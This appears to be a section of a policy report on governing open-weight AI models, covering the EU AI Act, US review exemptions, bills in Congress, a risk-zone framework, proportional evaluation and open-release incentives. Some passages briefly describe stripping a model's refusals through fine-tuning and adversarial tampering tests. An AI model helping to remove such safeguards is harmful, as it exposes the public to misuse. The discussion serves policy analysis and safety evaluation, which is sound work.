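The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers are exempt from the first two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and basic information about its architecture and use.

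A model loses this exemption if it poses "systemic risk", meaning that its capabilities or reach could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model on other grounds, such as its capabilities or number of users.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token of text. A model like Inkling, which uses about 41 billion parameters at a time, would reach the threshold after

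10^25 ÷ (6 × 41 × 10^9) ≈ 4.1 × 10^13 tokens,

or about 41 trillion. If the same model used all 975 billion of its parameters for every token, it would reach the threshold after only 1.7 trillion. Developers can therefore build very large models that stay below the threshold for longer, so the Commission's power to designate a model by its capabilities matters.

The duties for models with systemic risk apply to both open and closed models. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* lists them as model evaluations, adversarial testing, reports of serious incidents and protection against cyber attacks. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. According to Özcan and colleagues, the code encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users, because open models are hard to monitor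 after release. The French developer Mistral had reportedly committed to the code by July 2025.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

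These powers work less well for open weights than for hosted models. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, and a recall wouldn't reach copies on private machines. The prospect of a fine may still persuade a developer to test its model earlier, at least if the developer does business in Europe.

The law may also fail to cover people who make a model dangerous by modifying it. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal "provider" if the changes significantly alter its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set a rough threshold for this, which is using more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Dangerous changes can take far less. The main attack on the Deep Ignorance models used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to train them. A person who strips a model's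 refusals and reposts it would therefore probably not take on a provider's duties.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services also cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with the problems of advanced AI. In more recent guidance, the Chinese standards committee TC260 asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. This guidance is more relevant to the concerns about open weights, but a prohibited-use clause does little to stop someone who already intends to break the law.

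### The American exemption for open models

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, citing people familiar with the matter, reports that officials told American companies on August 4 that Chinese open-weight models would not be tested under the resulting framework. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* says the White House, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had no immediate comment.

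The exemption from US frontier model review seems to apply to open models generally. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) describe it this way in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, writes that it reportedly includes models made by American companies. When these reports appeared, the government had not published the framework and had no plans to, so outsiders couldn't check its exact terms.

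A practical argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American programme can't make a Chinese company submit anything, and CAISI can download public weights and test them without permission, as it did with GLM-5.3. But CAISI published that assessment 20 days after the release. The exemption therefore denies CAISI an early look at the models for which one would be most useful, even though American developers such as NVIDIA and OpenAI might have agreed to provide it.

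National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration wants to support American open-source AI, and argued that regulation would be "obsolete 48 hours after" the necessary process was completed. This is a fair objection to laws that specify particular benchmarks, but a less convincing one to a general duty to test for dangerous abilities before release, because regulators could update the tests without changing the duty.

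The computer scientist Ion Stoica raises a different objection to American restrictions in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall), arguing that limiting American developers is unlikely to stop malicious people from getting comparable models elsewhere. His argument is strongest when a foreign open model is just as capable. It doesn't support publishing an American model that is well ahead of every alternative.

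### Bills in Congress

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, sponsored by Republican congressman Gabe Evans, is a bill to promote American open models and investigate foreign ones. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities* (2026) dates its introduction to August 27, and a House subcommittee passed the bill five days later.

The Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Commerce Department to identify barriers to adopting American open models and develop policies to help people adopt them, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026). The department would also assess models from "foreign adversaries" for data and supply chain risks, censorship, safeguards against misuse, and abilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would publish its findings and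 compare the foreign models with American ones on adoption, cost, capabilities and performance.

Regular public assessments would help companies choose a model. But the comparison that Evans's office describes does not include safety, so the department could report that a Chinese model's safeguards are easy to remove without checking whether an American model has the same weakness. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accuses the bill of "blatant double standards" in *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*. The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but its criticism is reasonable on misuse, because a model that helps someone make a weapon is dangerous regardless of who trained it. Some other risks, such as censorship, do depend partly on where a model comes from.

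As described by its sponsor, the bill gives the government work to do but doesn't require developers to test anything. Other proposals would. In June 2026 Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft covering companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these companies would have to:

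- publish a safety plan for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping with a weapon or cyber attack that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage
- hire licensed independent auditors every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems
- publish the risks they assessed, the results and their response before releasing a new model

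Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The disclosure rule would address the main weakness of the Inkling release, where Thinking Machines published its conclusions about dangerous abilities without the scores. But the revenue requirement could exclude a small company with a very capable open model, even though the company's revenue doesn't affect what someone can do with the model after downloading it.

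The draft led to the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that in November the act's sponsors had not decided how far it would override state laws. The article also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

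A shutdown power would work much better for hosted models than for open ones, because it wouldn't reach copies of an open model running on other people's computers. Many open models would probably fall outside the bill anyway, because the people who download the weights pay the developer nothing.

Senate negotiators have discussed a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The blocking power could apply before a release, as it would have to for open weights. To decide when to block an open-weight model, the government would need a test of modified copies.

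The midterm elections make the fate of all these bills harder to predict. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and bills that haven't passed by then will lapse. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, but that it is still unclear what Congress will do.

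### Sorting open models by risk

In 2025, Özcan and colleagues proposed that more capable open models should meet stricter conditions before release, with some weights available only to verified users. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI and Z.ai published in November 2026, develops a similar idea in more detail and divides models into three zones.

| Zone | Level of risk | Decision |
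|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for copies without safeguards or retrained for harm | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable only if the developer and hosting sites take further precautions | Restrict or stage access, for example by hosting the model or approving individual researchers |
| Red | Unacceptable because the model crosses a "red line" for a particular danger | Suspend the release and evaluate the model again |

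To choose a zone, a reviewer considers where people might use the model, who might misuse it and what it could do after retraining. The reviewer then weighs these against society's ability to withstand any resulting harm. The same model could be acceptable in a society with good defences but too dangerous in one without them. This makes sense in principle, but public weights reach every country at once, including those with the weakest defences.

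Under the framework, developers need to run worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning before release to find out what the model can do in the hands of well-resourced attackers. The tests cover such attackers because ordinary users can download copies that experts have altered.

Reviewers would still have a lot of discretion because the framework recommends a "holistic judgment" across the four considerations, with no fixed test for each. Two reviewers could choose different zones based on the same results. METR encountered a similar problem when it asked OpenAI for the criteria behind its gpt-oss decision.

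The framework cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which, according to the framework, vetted partners evaluated the model before Z.ai opened the API and broader access. But My Big Plunge reported that customers had API access from launch. More importantly, GLM-5.3's model card includes no results from the fine-tuning tests that Z.ai now considers necessary under its framework. Z.ai released the model before it published the framework, so it didn't break a promise by omitting them. Outsiders can now ask whether Z.ai will publish these results for its next frontier model.

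### Matching the test to the risk

Nobody could test every open model this thoroughly. Casper and colleagues point out that there are thousands of them and that tampering tests are particularly expensive. TamperBench required 7,560 attempts to test 21 models against nine attacks, with 40 settings for each combination, and none of those models had more than eight billion parameters.

Proportional evaluation matches testing effort to risk so that the work stays manageable. Paskov, Rodriguez, Dev and Casper (2026) argue for using it with open models in *Open Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*. Concordia AI and Z.ai cite that paper in arguing that developers should design tests around the particular risks of open weights instead of borrowing methods meant for closed models. Their framework reserves the most intensive testing and outside audits for open models that exceed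 the closed frontier. Models at the frontier get standardised tests, and those well below it get simpler ones.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) suggests weighing how much an evaluation would reveal against the burden it imposes. Evaluators could start with simple prompts or multiple-choice questions. If the model does badly enough, they may be able to rule out a serious risk and skip the more expensive tests.

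This could save a lot of work, but evaluators of open models would have to be careful in choosing tests that use few resources. For example, an evaluator who judged the released gpt-oss-120b by its score on the long-form biology questions would have mistaken refusals for a lack of knowledge. This is less of a problem with multiple-choice questions about harmless related knowledge, since removing refusals barely changed the Llama models' scores on them. Evaluators could also remove a model's refusals before the first round, which takes relatively few resources.

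A low-risk result can also go out of date, as Z.ai showed when it made GLM-5.2's base model much better at hacking. The framework therefore calls for developers to retest after significant changes to a model's training, tools or form of release. Once the weights are public, other people can make the same kinds of changes without having to retest the model.

### Open releases in exchange for antitrust protection

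The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, worries that American companies publish too few open models. Its paper *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites Hugging Face figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. The paper attributes this partly to irregular American releases, which are hard for developers to plan around.

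The leading American labs want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The institute would limit this protection to labs that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each passes an independent risk evaluation.

This would have labs make a commitment about future models, which published tools don't include. The independent evaluation could also stop a release, which outside testers usually can't do. Much would depend on who chose the evaluators, whether they tested retrained copies, and what happened when a model failed. If missing a scheduled release put a lab's legal protection at risk, the lab would have a strong reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

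The institute accepts that the models would have to be good enough to beat Chinese alternatives and still safe enough to publish, and that the range between the two may be narrow. In hacking, that range may not exist, because an American open model that beat GLM-5.3 at finding and exploiting flaws would be more useful to attackers than anything they can download now. The trade would work better for models that compete on price, languages or ordinary business tasks.

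### Pledge, tool and law side by side

The table compares the three approaches as they apply to open-weight models. The legal column describes the EU's AI Act, because the American bills had not become law.

| | Voluntary pledge | Published tool | Legal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can check** | The company and any auditor it admits; the public sees only what they disclose | Anyone with the weights, the hardware and the skill | The Commission, which can demand documents and run its own evaluations |
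| **What it covers** | The models and risks the company agreed to include, until it revises the pledge | The particular model or tasks published, with no promise about later ones | Current and future models that meet the legal definitions, with more duties for those that pose systemic risk |
| **What follows a failure** | Criticism, and possibly a change of policy | Public evidence that others can use, but no duty for the developer to respond | Fines and orders to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, though these can't retrieve downloaded copies |
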